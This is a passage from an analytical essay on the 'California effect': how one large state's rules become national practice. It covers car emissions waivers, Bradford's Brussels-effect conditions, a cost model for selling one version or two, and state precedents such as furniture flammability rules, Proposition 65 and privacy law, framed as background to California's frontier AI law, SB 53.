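# The California Effect: How One Large State's Rules Become National Practice, and Whether Its Frontier AI Law Has

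## What the California effect is and where the idea came from

The California effect is the tendency of firms and governments to move towards the stricter rules of a large market they depend on. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named it in 1995. The name refers to California's regulation of car exhaust, which began in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government had its own programme. Other states later adopted California's limits, and federal standards moved towards them.

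Vogel (1995) set out the California effect in *Trading up* as an answer to critics of free trade, who predicted a race to the bottom in which governments compete for mobile companies by weakening labour and environmental law. The American precedent was Delaware. A company may take its charter, the document that legally creates it, from any state and do business in all the others. States relaxed their company law to win revenue from chartering, and Delaware won with the rules most favourable to management. The term "Delaware effect" now covers any case of jurisdictions loosening rules to attract firms, and the California effect is its opposite.

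The Delaware effect and the California effect differ in how easily a company can avoid a state's rules. A company that dislikes its home state's charter law can recharter in Delaware and keep all its customers. But California's exhaust limits apply to the cars a company sells there, so a carmaker can avoid them only by giving up its sales in the state.

Vogel called his mechanism "trading up", and *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) later restated it. When a large, rich jurisdiction sets a strict standard for a product, foreign firms that want to sell there redesign the product to meet it. Those firms then have reason to ask their own governments for the stricter standard, because they would save money by making one version instead of a strict one for export and a laxer one for home, and because their rivals at home have not paid for the redesign. They often ally with environmental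 groups that want the same rule on principle. Vogel attached conditions to this mechanism and accepted that it might hold only for rules about products, not for rules about how factories make them.

Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, applies the mechanism to cars sold across borders. An exporter that faces a new emission standard abroad can add a second production line or convert all its production. Because two lines cost more, Saikawa argues, the exporter converts, then lobbies for the same standard at home so that cheaper, dirtier local cars do not undercut it. Events after 1970 fit this account fairly well. The United States proposed standards that year to cut exhaust emissions by 90 per cent. Japan, which exported cars to America, tightened its own rules soon afterwards and had them in force in 1978, while the Americans postponed theirs until 1983. Germany and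 the United Kingdom, Europe's two large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the proposal.

### Three things that "spread" can mean

People say that a rule has spread when any of three different things has happened. In de facto adoption, firms follow one jurisdiction's rule everywhere, although no other jurisdiction requires it. In de jure adoption, or copying, another legislature enacts the same or a similar rule. In the third case, the federal government makes the rule federal law, so it applies nationwide.

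A firm that voluntarily follows California's rule in Texas can stop without breaking Texas law. If Texas copies the rule, the firm must follow it there. If Congress enacts it, California's own version may no longer matter.

Trading up can fall into more than one of these categories. A firm may keep two production lines and still lobby for the stricter rule at home, which can lead to copying without de facto adoption. Or it may convert all its production and ask its government for nothing, which produces de facto adoption without a new law. Vogel and Kagan reserve the name "California effect" for change that market forces bring about, and treat change made by political bodies separately. Their example of the latter is the European Union. German, Dutch and Danish product standards kept other members' goods out of those countries, and the Union responded to this market pressure in areas such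 as car emissions by raising the common standard to roughly their level.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford distinguishes de facto from de jure adoption in her account of the Brussels effect, the spread of European Union rules to the rest of the world. For California's new artificial intelligence law, the question is de facto adoption, meaning whether firms change their practices nationwide when only California requires it. The car case is the usual evidence that they do, though federal law and copying by other states also played a large part in it.

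### Why California may write its own exhaust rules

In 1965 Congress gave the federal government power to set emission standards for new cars. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, had told senators that if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each passed a different law, "you would go out of your mind" trying to design engines for them all. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), California had its own standards by 1967 and several other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers asked for a single national standard. Congress largely agreed, and barred the states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

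So ordinary copying was already under way when Congress stopped it. California won an exception to the ban because its delegation persuaded colleagues that the state had unusually bad air and a head start in regulating it. The exception directs the federal government to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own emission standards before 30 March 1966. It does not name California, but only California qualified. The Senate accepted the compromise partly because carmakers would face one variation rather than fifty.

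The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now decides whether to grant the waivers. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. EPA may then refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the federal provision on vehicle standards. In half a century EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one, according to Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

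In 1977, ten years after the ban, Congress again let other states copy California's standards. Many states were missing federal air-quality deadlines and wanted cleaner cars. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act lets them adopt California's standards if theirs are identical, California holds a waiver for them, and carmakers get two years' notice. They may not write their own. By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the rules. The California Air Resources Board, which writes the rules, estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7 per cent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles and 25.4 per cent of those of heavy vehicles.

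### California cars and 49-state cars

Under the first waiver law, passed in 1967, carmakers could build one version of a car for California and another, to federal limits, for everywhere else, and for years they did. Congressional negotiators still described the market that way in 1990, when they amended section 177 so that no state could force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", meaning anything other than a California vehicle or what their report called a "49-state Federal vehicle".

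This fits poorly with the idea that a firm facing two standards converts all its production to the stricter one. California was the largest state market for cars, and carmakers could not abandon it. They met its rules there but did not routinely do so in other states, such as Ohio. Making two versions cost more than making one, but evidently not enough to stop firms from selling the cheaper car where the law allowed it.

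The move towards a single clean car came through a bargain in the 1990s. In 1990 California approved its low-emission vehicle programme, which required each maker to bring down the average emissions of the new cars it sold in the state. For passenger cars, the limit on one class of smog-forming gases fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. A separate mandate required zero-emission vehicles, which at the time meant battery-electric cars, to make up 2 per cent of large makers' sales in the state by 1998, rising to 10 per cent in 2003.

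In October 1991 thirteen northeastern states pledged to adopt California's programme, and Massachusetts, New York and Maine soon did. Two years later the carmakers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in the 49 states outside California if the northeastern states gave up the programme, above all its electric-car mandate. More than four years of negotiation led to the National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which supplied cleaner cars to the Northeast from 1999 and to the rest of the country from 2001. EPA told carmakers who joined that they would be able to design and test to "one set of standards nationwide". That promise would have meant little to companies already building a single car for the whole country. The agency also calculated that the Northeast would get cleaner air this way than by copying California, partly because cars from other regions drive or move there.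 Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont still refused the deal because they wanted to keep the electric-car mandate.

In 1996 California repealed the mandate for model years 1998 to 2002, after an expert panel found that the batteries would not be ready. In return, the seven carmakers then subject to the mandate agreed to introduce low-emission cars nationwide, years before federal law could have required them.

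This was partly de facto adoption, since no statute compelled the makers to sell the cleaner car in, say, Kansas. But according to the National Research Council, they would have had no incentive to agree to it without the technology that California's programme had produced and other states' legal right to adopt that programme. The size of California's own market had not been enough to persuade them. They agreed because many other states might adopt its programme, under a right that Congress had created in 1977.

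Federal law then caught up. EPA's next national standards, known as Tier 2, began with the 2004 model year, and the National Research Council considers California's programme the main reason for their strictness. The first federal emission standards had also borrowed largely from California's, and California required on-board emissions diagnostics in 1988, two years before Congress did. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, summarise Vogel's book and 1997 article as arguing that California had led on car emissions since the early 1970s, and on this record that seems right. But a state can lead because Congress and EPA later write its rules into federal law, in which case the followers are governments.

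California's electric-car mandate did not go national, and the state weakened it repeatedly. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion developing zero-emission cars, and in 2006 the National Research Council judged the experiment a failure whose costs had stayed within a small part of the national market. This counts against any simple version of the California effect, because the rule was strict and carmakers could not leave the California market, yet they fought to keep it from spreading to other states.

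### What happens when the permission goes

A better test of de facto adoption is whether firms still follow California's rule when it loses its legal force. Something like that test occurred in September 2019, when the first Trump administration's EPA withdrew parts of a 2013 waiver covering greenhouse gases and zero-emission cars. The Stanford University publication & the West wrote at the time that California's rules had become the de facto national standard and that carmakers did not design vehicles for different standards. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep meeting its standards regardless. They had already invested in cleaner fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars.

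This is the strongest evidence for de facto adoption in this history, but it has limits. The market that gave California its influence, about a third of American car sales by the publication's count, included the dozen or so states that had copied its rules. The carmakers had also signed agreements rather than following a rule unprompted. And they had reason to think the waiver might be restored, as it was in 2022 under the next administration.

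Congress went further in 2025 by using the Congressional Review Act to cancel three waivers. The 1996 Act lets Congress quickly cancel a federal agency's new rules, with Senate debate capped at ten hours. EPA had always treated waivers as orders concerning one state, which the Act does not cover, but in February 2025 it sent these three to Congress as rules. The Government Accountability Office, which Congress relies on for such classifications, concluded that they were not rules, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. The Senate adopted a point of order to get past the objection, and President Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June 2025.

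The resolutions cancelled the waivers for Advanced Clean Cars II (emission standards for new cars from the 2026 model year), a requirement that sales of zero-emission trucks rise, and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines. Under the Act, an agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it. If the resolutions stand, a future EPA that favoured these waivers could not simply restore them the way it restored one in 2022. The cancellations also affect other states, because Section 177 lets them adopt only standards for which California holds a waiver.

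California and ten states that had adopted one or more of the three programmes sued the same day, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. United States*. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reports that at a hearing in February 2026 the judge appeared open to dismissing at least some of their claims. The case was still pending in September. In March, the Justice Department filed a separate suit, arguing that federal energy law displaces California's carbon dioxide limits for cars regardless of what happens to the waivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sues California Over Car Emissions Rules* (2026).

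On 12 June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009, and in July it sent another two. On 2 September Judge Howell granted a preliminary injunction and, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*, ordered EPA to restore the four June waivers to their status as orders. Chiem (2026), in *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*, reported on 15 October that the state had asked the court to void the agency's action altogether. For now, California has lost its newest programmes but keeps older ones, including its 2009 greenhouse-gas standards, under the preliminary injunction.

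California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on a few large companies that develop the most capable AI models and have customers in every state. In the car case, it is hard to separate the influence of California's rule on firms from the effects of federal law and of other states copying the rule. California needed no federal waiver to enact SB 53, so the law offers a clearer test of whether one state's requirement is enough to make firms follow its rule across the country.

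## The conditions under which one market's rule spreads

In Vogel's theory, as Vogel and Kagan restate it, the spread of strict rules depends on three conditions. A large, rich market must have strict rules, some producers must gain when other places adopt those rules, and that gain must exceed what the rules cost them.

The political scientist Miles Kahler pointed out that the condition about the market assumes places with large, rich markets prefer strict rules. They usually do for pollution and consumer safety, which richer places tend to regulate more heavily. But in finance or telecommunications, a rich country may prefer loose rules, partly because its own firms lobby for them, and then the loose rules spread instead.

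Besides exporters, firms based in the strict market may gain if they can meet a strict rule more easily than foreign competitors can. Vogel and Kagan call the alliances that both groups form with campaigners "Baptists and bootleggers", an economists' phrase that refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on religious grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competition. Vogel argues that international trade produces more of these alliances, because a firm with foreign rivals has more to gain from a rule that burdens those rivals.

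According to Kahler, a strict rule can spread only if it adds no more to a firm's production costs than the firm gains by working to similar standards at home and abroad and by forcing its competitors to meet them. Environmental rules have often met this condition. Vogel and Kagan cite research by David Wheeler of the World Bank, who found that pollution control costs most firms relatively little. A rule that doubled the cost of a product would probably not spread, however large the market that imposed it.

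The strict jurisdiction also needs the legal power to keep out goods that break its rule. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, explain that firms in both strict and lax jurisdictions want a common product standard because separate standards split the market. If the strict jurisdiction can exclude goods that fall short, the common standard is likely to be strict. If it must admit them, its own firms bear a cost that their competitors avoid, and its government comes under pressure to relax the rule. For rules about how factories make goods, most of the scholars they review expect governments to converge on the laxest version.

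### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford reworked the theory to explain why European Union (EU) rules have so much influence outside Europe. *The Brussels Effect* (2012) argues that the EU can export its rules without using international institutions or asking other countries to cooperate. *Exporting Standards* (2014) gives five conditions under which any jurisdiction could do the same.

The jurisdiction needs a large market, but its influence over a firm depends on how much of the firm's business it accounts for and whether the firm could sell elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals, had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars to the EU. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many there, adapted.

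A large market cannot spread its rules without regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which applies Bradford's theory to AI, describes how wide the gap between legal powers and their use can be. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's annual turnover. Ireland's regulator has much of the responsibility for enforcing it against Amazon, Facebook and Google. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

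The jurisdiction must also want strict rules. The strictest rule is the one that spreads, because a product that meets it will usually satisfy laxer rules too. Bradford notes that if one jurisdiction is stricter on one point and a second is stricter on another, a firm that cannot make separate versions of its product must follow a combined standard stricter than either jurisdiction chose.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule must apply to something that cannot easily move, which she calls an inelastic target. Consumers rarely leave Europe to escape its food safety rules, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to comply. A European tax on financial transactions would not meet this condition, because traders could take their business to another financial centre.

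These four conditions give a jurisdiction power over what firms do in its own market. The fifth, non-divisibility, determines whether the firms then behave the same way elsewhere. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that this condition "does the most analytical work" in her theory.

### What stops a firm from splitting its conduct

Divisibility is how cheaply a firm can comply in one jurisdiction and behave differently elsewhere. Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic obstacles to it.

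Mergers are her example of a legal obstacle. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and US authorities had cleared the deal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the European decision ended the merger worldwide.

In one of Bradford's examples of a technical obstacle, Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices globally. She adds that such obstacles may not last, since a company that would profit from separating its markets has a reason to develop the technology to do it.

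Another of Bradford's technical examples is the EU's emissions trading scheme, which as originally designed required airlines to hold permits for every flight landing in or leaving Europe. An airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for all of the flight's emissions, though only 9 per cent occurred in EU airspace. This looks more like the legislators' choice than a technical limit. They could have counted only the emissions over Europe, and airlines could then have complied for that part of the journey alone. Bradford treats divisibility as largely outside a government's control, but the airline case suggests that legislators can reduce it by attaching a duty to something a firm cannot split.

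The economic obstacles are the same as in the California effect. Dow Chemical said all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it was sold, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 per cent of its output. Genetically modified crops are hard to separate by market for both technical and economic reasons. An American farmer could grow approved varieties for Europe and others for customers at home, but would need to keep pollen from drifting between fields and use separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some farmers decided to grow only the varieties Europe allows.

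Other products and practices divide easily. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could vary prices, release dates and content by region. An employer can pay each country's legal minimum wage and lose little by doing so. Bradford also puts car emissions in this group, because carmakers use different technologies to meet different national and regional standards. Her classification is awkward for a theory named after California's exhaust rules, but it fits the decades when carmakers built separate cars for California and the other 49 states.

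### Where Vogel and Bradford disagree

Vogel's theory is mainly about how laws change. Exporters lobby their own government until it copies the strict rule. Bradford thinks governments often don't copy it. She argues that in competition policy, privacy and food safety, much of global business follows EU rules while other governments, including the US government, keep their own. Her theory is therefore mostly about de facto adoption, and she expects any copying by governments to come after firms have adjusted.

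Vogel and Bradford also describe firms' attitudes differently. In Vogel's account, exporters come to support the strict rule because it helps them against their competitors. In Bradford's, firms would usually prefer another rule and comply only because losing the market would cost them more. This difference affects what counts as evidence, since a company that lobbies against a rule while following it everywhere fits Bradford's account but is hard to explain with Vogel's.

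Bradford also extends the mechanism to privacy and competition law, whereas Vogel and Kagan doubted that it worked for much beyond product standards. She says that earlier work on the California effect overlooked regulatory capacity, inelastic targets and every obstacle to divisibility except economies of scale. The criticism seems fair for capacity and for the legal and technical obstacles, but it is less fair for inelastic targets, because Vogel's contrast between California and Delaware already depends on whether the target can move.

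Bradford's version is the more useful of the two for a single American state, because it deals directly with firms that change their conduct where no law requires it. But Bradford lists the conditions without explaining how they trade off. A very large market with a fairly divisible product might or might not set the rule for everyone else, and one has to compare costs to find out.

### One version, two versions or none

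A company that faces a strict new rule in one market first decides whether to stay in that market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a non-compliant version for other places. Siegmann and Anderljung draw these choices as a decision tree. De facto adoption occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

For the second decision, Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit the company would make outside the regulated market with each version. If customers there would pay the same for both, and no other jurisdiction has its own rules, only costs matter and a simple model needs only four quantities. Let Q be the number of units the company sells nationally, s the state's share of those sales, c the extra cost of making each unit comply, and k the fixed cost of keeping two versions, such as a second production line and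 separate testing.

Complying everywhere costs cQ. Keeping two versions costs csQ, for the units sold in the state, plus k. One national version is cheaper when

cQ < csQ + k, which rearranges to c(1 − s)Q < k.

The left side of the rearranged version is the cost of extending compliance to customers whose own law does not require it. The right side is what the company saves by not keeping two versions of the product. The one-off cost of designing a compliant product does not appear because the company pays it either way.

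Suppose a company sells 1,000,000 units a year, 12 per cent of them in the state, and compliance adds $50 to the cost of each. Extending compliance to the other 880,000 units costs $44 million a year. If keeping two versions would cost more than that, the company sells the compliant version everywhere and the state's rule becomes national practice. If it would cost less, the company sells both versions and the rule has no effect outside the state.

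The company stays in the state only if the cheaper option costs less than the profit it earns there before compliance costs. When k is $60 million, the cheaper option is a single version, at $50 million. The company sells 120,000 units in the state, so it needs a profit of about $417 on each. When k is $20 million, the cheaper option is two versions, at $26 million, and a profit of about $217 on each is enough. So when a product is hard to divide, the companies that stay are more likely to adopt the rule nationally, but more companies have a reason to leave.

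The state's size has little effect on the choice between one version and two. Extending compliance to the rest of the country would cost $49.5 million if the state had 1 per cent of national sales, and $44 million if it had 12 per cent. If k is $20 million, a single version becomes cheaper only when the state has more than 60 per cent of national sales, far more than any American state has. A group of states with the same rule can reduce the cost further. States that follow California's standards register roughly 40 per cent of new light vehicles, and at that share the cost of extending compliance falls to $30 million.

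Market size matters far more to the decision to stay. In the state with 1 per cent of sales, the company sells only 10,000 units, so if k is $60 million, it would need a profit of $5,000 on each to justify staying.

A large company may be less likely to apply one market's rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a bigger market outside the regulated one makes it easier to absorb the fixed cost of a second product. If the company in the example sold ten times as many units and k stayed at $60 million, extending compliance would cost $440 million, so it would keep two versions. A rule aimed at the largest companies therefore applies to those best able to afford a separate version for one state, unless the cost of that version rises with company size.

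### When compliance costs nothing per customer

Some duties, such as publishing a document once, cost the same however many customers a company has. For these duties c is zero, so the left side of the test is also zero, and any positive k makes a single version cheaper whatever the state's share.

Market size still matters to whether a company stays in a state, because the company must weigh the one-off cost of the required document against its profit there. If the document costs $1 million to produce, a state with 10,000 sales is worth keeping as long as the company earns more than $100 on each sale. A state much smaller than California could therefore set a publication rule for the whole country.

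A one-off duty may still be expensive. If a company has to publish a document that helps its competitors, they can read it anywhere, so the company must weigh the whole loss against its profit in one state. Complying makes sense only if that state's market is large enough for the profit to exceed the loss.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the preferences of customers in other states, who may prefer one version to the other. If they would pay $20 more for the compliant version, its net cost falls from $50 a unit to $30, and extending compliance costs $26.4 million instead of $44 million. If the rule makes the product worse and they would pay $30 less, the net cost rises to $80 a unit and extending compliance costs $70.4 million, so the company keeps two versions even when k is $60 million. Siegmann and Anderljung think customers may take compliance with a well-made rule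 as a sign that a product is trustworthy, which would favour a single version.

Reputation can have a similar effect even when few customers would pay more. Bradford says some firms that could divide their production choose not to, because they want a uniform brand or cannot risk telling some customers that their interests count for less than those of Europeans. This pressure is probably strongest when the difference between versions is easy to see and concerns safety.

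Legal risk usually adds to the cost of keeping two versions. A non-compliant unit may reach the strict state through resale or a traveling customer. Selling a safer version in one state also makes it easier for a customer injured in another to argue that the company could have prevented the harm. But publicly promising to follow a rule everywhere carries some legal risk too, because a company that breaks the promise can face claims that it misled people.

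Companies also respond to laws they expect. A company that thinks other states will copy the rule expects s to rise, and may decide that a second version would not be in use long enough to repay its cost. It then complies nationally before any other state has acted, partly in response to laws that do not yet exist, though its decision can look like the effect of one state's market alone. If it expects Congress to displace the rule, it has a reason to put off any expensive national change. Copying also helps only if the copies are compatible, because no single version can satisfy conflicting rules.

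The model also treats each company as if it had no competitors. A company that complies everywhere may lose sales to a rival that does not. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that this is less of a problem in a market with a few large companies, because they can all adopt the same standard and none falls behind. They suggest the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide, as a possible example.

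Finally, a company may stay in the state and disobey the rule if the likely penalty is smaller than the cost of complying. In that case, there is no compliant version to spread.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Siegmann and Anderljung applied these ideas to AI in August 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They kept Bradford's general approach but considered the market's structure as well as its size, because a rule can only spread through companies that sell in more than one place. They also replaced non-divisibility with a direct comparison between the cost of keeping separate products and the cost of selling the same one everywhere.

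Conditions in the AI market looked favourable to the spread of EU rules. The EU had an estimated 15 per cent or more of the world market, and multinational companies dominated the industry. But the EU's proposal placed its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission estimated at 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. Many of those systems, such as software for judging creditworthiness or for government agencies, came from suppliers who worked mostly in one region and would not apply the rule elsewhere.

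Their most useful idea for AI is "early forking". Some rules require a developer to change a system early, for example in pre-training, the first and most general phase of training, so keeping a non-compliant version would mean developing and maintaining two systems side by side. Other rules require only a surface change, such as a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, which a company can show to Europeans and leave out elsewhere at little cost. In the cost model, early forking makes k very large and a surface change makes it very small.

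On this basis they expected de facto adoption of some requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. They expected duties to tell people they were dealing with AI to have only a weak effect, although companies that removed the label in some countries might come to look dishonest. They thought adoption was likely in some cases for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built, depending partly on whether the final law covered these models and whether compliance required splitting off a separate version early in development.

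These were forecasts, and they called their conclusions tentative. Part of their evidence came from earlier European laws, which many companies, but not all, had voluntarily followed outside Europe. They cite a 2019 Princeton University thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans.

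Siegmann and Anderljung only briefly mention a possible "California Effect" in AI, by which they mean that Californian rules might influence federal regulation. They do not examine whether companies would follow a Californian AI rule across the country without a federal law.

### Selling in a state and being based there

The cost model concerns companies that sell in a state. A state can also regulate what companies based there do in their offices and laboratories. If it requires a laboratory to test a product in a certain way, every customer gets the tested product, even if the company sells nothing in that state.

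But a company can escape this kind of rule by moving, without losing any customers, just as it can avoid another state's corporate law by incorporating in Delaware.

Moving a laboratory is harder than changing a charter. Vogel and Kagan report that studies of environmental regulation generally found little effect on where firms chose to locate. Holzinger and Sommerer review more mixed evidence. Arik Levinson found no systematic link between differences in state environmental rules and where manufacturers put their plants. Michael Greenstone found that American counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter regulation, lost jobs and investment in polluting industries compared with other counties. Companies do not seem to relocate whenever a rule is strict, but an expensive rule can still affect where they expand.

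California has both kinds of power over AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there and also sell to its residents. If one of them follows a Californian rule nationwide, either its location or its Californian customers could be the reason. Nationwide compliance by a developer with no offices in the state would be better evidence of the power that comes from market access.

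## Five state rules that did or did not become national practice

Outside the car industry, some state rules have changed what firms do across the country, and others have had little effect beyond the state that made them. Four of the five cases here are from California and one is from Texas. They are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often state rules spread. But their outcomes differ enough to check whether the theory's conditions distinguish the rules that spread from those that didn't.

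### Furniture foam

In 1975 California adopted Technical Bulletin 117, a fire standard for upholstered furniture. It required filling materials such as polyurethane foam to withstand a small open flame for at least 12 seconds. Foam burns easily, so manufacturers added flame-retardant chemicals to it.

About a tenth of Americans lived in California at the time, so a manufacturer that treated all its foam would pay to treat roughly nine sofas for other states for each one it sold in California. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture*, which deals mainly with British rules, notes that retardants are much more expensive than the plastic they protect, so manufacturers are unlikely to use more than a test requires. The alternative was to make one version for California and another for everywhere else.

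Many manufacturers made all the furniture they sold in the United States to California's standard instead of making a separate version for California, according to *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*. *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance* also attributes the spread of flame retardants to the size of the Californian market. Buyers elsewhere could not see whether a cushion contained retardants, and few would have objected to furniture that was supposed to resist fire, so manufacturers probably lost no sales by adding them.

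Chemical measurements support part of this account. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* reports that the United States and Canada used about 46,000 metric tons of a retardant called penta-BDE between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture. Americans had up to ten times as much of this family of chemicals in their bodies as Europeans did. But *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* cites research that found seven to ten times more penta-BDE in Californian house dust than in dust from other parts of the United States and Canada. If manufacturers had treated every sofa, the levels should have been similar everywhere. The rule evidently reached other states, but much of the furniture there must have contained less of the chemical or none.

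By 2003 researchers knew that these chemicals persisted in the environment and built up in living things, and early studies suggested that they disrupted hormones and harmed developing brains. Critics also questioned whether the amounts in furniture did much to stop fires. American industry stopped making penta-BDE in 2004. By then people in other states had lived with penta-BDE for decades because of a standard that their own legislatures had not passed and could not repeal. Manufacturers have the same reason to follow a strict state rule nationwide when it does harm, because one national product still costs less than separate versions, though writers on the California effect tend to treat the spread of such rules as an improvement.

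California revised its furniture flammability bulletin in 2013, replacing the open-flame test with a smouldering test. From January 2014, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*, manufacturers no longer needed chemical flame retardants to comply. Those that had voluntarily followed the old standard in other states could stop using the chemicals there too. Congress later made the revised test a federal standard, which took effect in June 2021.

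### Proposition 65: warnings and ingredients

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, is the closest precedent for a law that works by disclosure. The state now lists more than 850 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A business may sell a product that contains a listed chemical, but it must warn people if the product is likely to expose them to more than a set level of risk.

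California has nearly 12 per cent of the country's population, so most firms with national sales want to stay in its market. The cost of making a separate version for California depends on how a firm complies. If it prints a warning, it can leave the warning off goods sold in other states, where the law does not require one. But the law firm Bergeson & Campbell says many companies cannot control where their products are finally sold, or find it impractical to try, which gives them a reason to label everything. If a firm removes the chemical instead, keeping a second version requires a separate recipe, ingredients, production runs and stock.

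Interviews with manufacturers suggest that many remove the chemical and do so nationally. In a 2025 study, Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. About 78 per cent said Proposition 65 had prompted them to reformulate products, according to The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds*, and companies told the researchers they would rather drop a chemical than post a warning. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* reports that firms tended to apply these changes to all their products. OEHHA, the state agency that maintains the list, says more cautiously that more than half of the manufacturers that reformulated for California also sold the new versions in other states. These are firms' own accounts, from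 a small group that agreed to talk.

Measurements of people's bodies offer a check on what firms told the interviewers. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, used blood and urine samples that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected between 1999 and 2016. They studied 37 chemicals. For 11 of these, California added the chemical to its list during the period, so there were samples from before and after. For each one they estimated an equation of this form:

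ln(concentration) = a + b × Listed + g × California + d × (Listed × California) + controls

"Listed" is 1 from the year of listing on and 0 before, and "California" is 1 for people who live there. The controls include age, sex, income and ethnicity. The coefficient b gives the change in other states after listing, and d gives any extra change in California. If firms had cleaned up only the goods they sold in California, concentrations should have fallen further there than elsewhere, making d negative.

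On average, d did not differ significantly from zero for any of the 11 chemicals. Concentrations of six of them fell by similar amounts in California and the rest of the country. The paper takes this as support for what manufacturers said about reformulating nationally.

But d would also be zero if Proposition 65 had no effect anywhere and something else reduced exposure across the country. Comparing a regulated state with its neighbours works well when the rule affects only that state. Here the hypothesis is that the rule spread, and the comparison cannot distinguish a rule that spread perfectly from one that did nothing. Other factors were certainly involved, since 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by the end of the period also declined. Knox and colleagues accept that they generally cannot isolate the law's influence.

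The evidence on substitutes is more persuasive. California listed bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics and can linings, in 2013. The median concentration in Americans then fell by 15 per cent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, while the median for bisphenol S, an unlisted close relative, rose by 20 per cent. Exposure to one phthalate, a plastics additive, fell after its listing in 2005, while exposure to an unlisted relative rose. A general trend towards safer products would not obviously produce this pattern, though public alarm about a particular chemical could. The pattern also means that part of what spread was a switch to substitutes that may be no safer.

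The comparison between California and other states is also imprecise. The survey visits only 15 places a year. For bisphenol A, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d is −0.07 to 0.3, so California's level could be anywhere from about 7 per cent lower to 35 per cent higher than if its trend had been parallel to that of the other states. This makes a much larger fall in California unlikely, but it does not establish that the two changes were equal.

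Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that payments in Proposition 65 enforcement cases funded part of the study. Two of its five authors also conducted the interviews, so the two studies are less independent than they may look. I still think nationwide reformulation is at least probable, because the interviews and the substitution patterns both support it and the data contain no sign that only Californians benefited.

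### Online privacy

A 2003 California law requires commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy where users can find it. The state's share of the US population, about 12 per cent, hardly mattered because a company needed to write the policy only once, and showing it only to Californians would have meant working out where each visitor was. Posting one policy for everybody became the usual practice. It is hard to tell how much of this the law caused, because many large sites already had privacy policies. The law also did little to limit what firms collected, since a firm could comply by describing whatever it did.

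The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 1 January 2020, lets Californians ask a company what data it holds about them, have that data deleted and refuse its sale. A company can confine these rights to California fairly cheaply by asking where a customer lives. Extending them to customers elsewhere costs money for each person who uses them, and a company that sells data also loses revenue each time somebody refuses.

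Brody (November 2019) reported in *Microsoft Will Extend Protection Promised by California Consumer Privacy Act* that Microsoft would give the law's "core rights" to customers throughout the United States. In its announcement, Microsoft complained that Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law. Many other companies added a section for California residents to their privacy policies and offered the new rights only to them.

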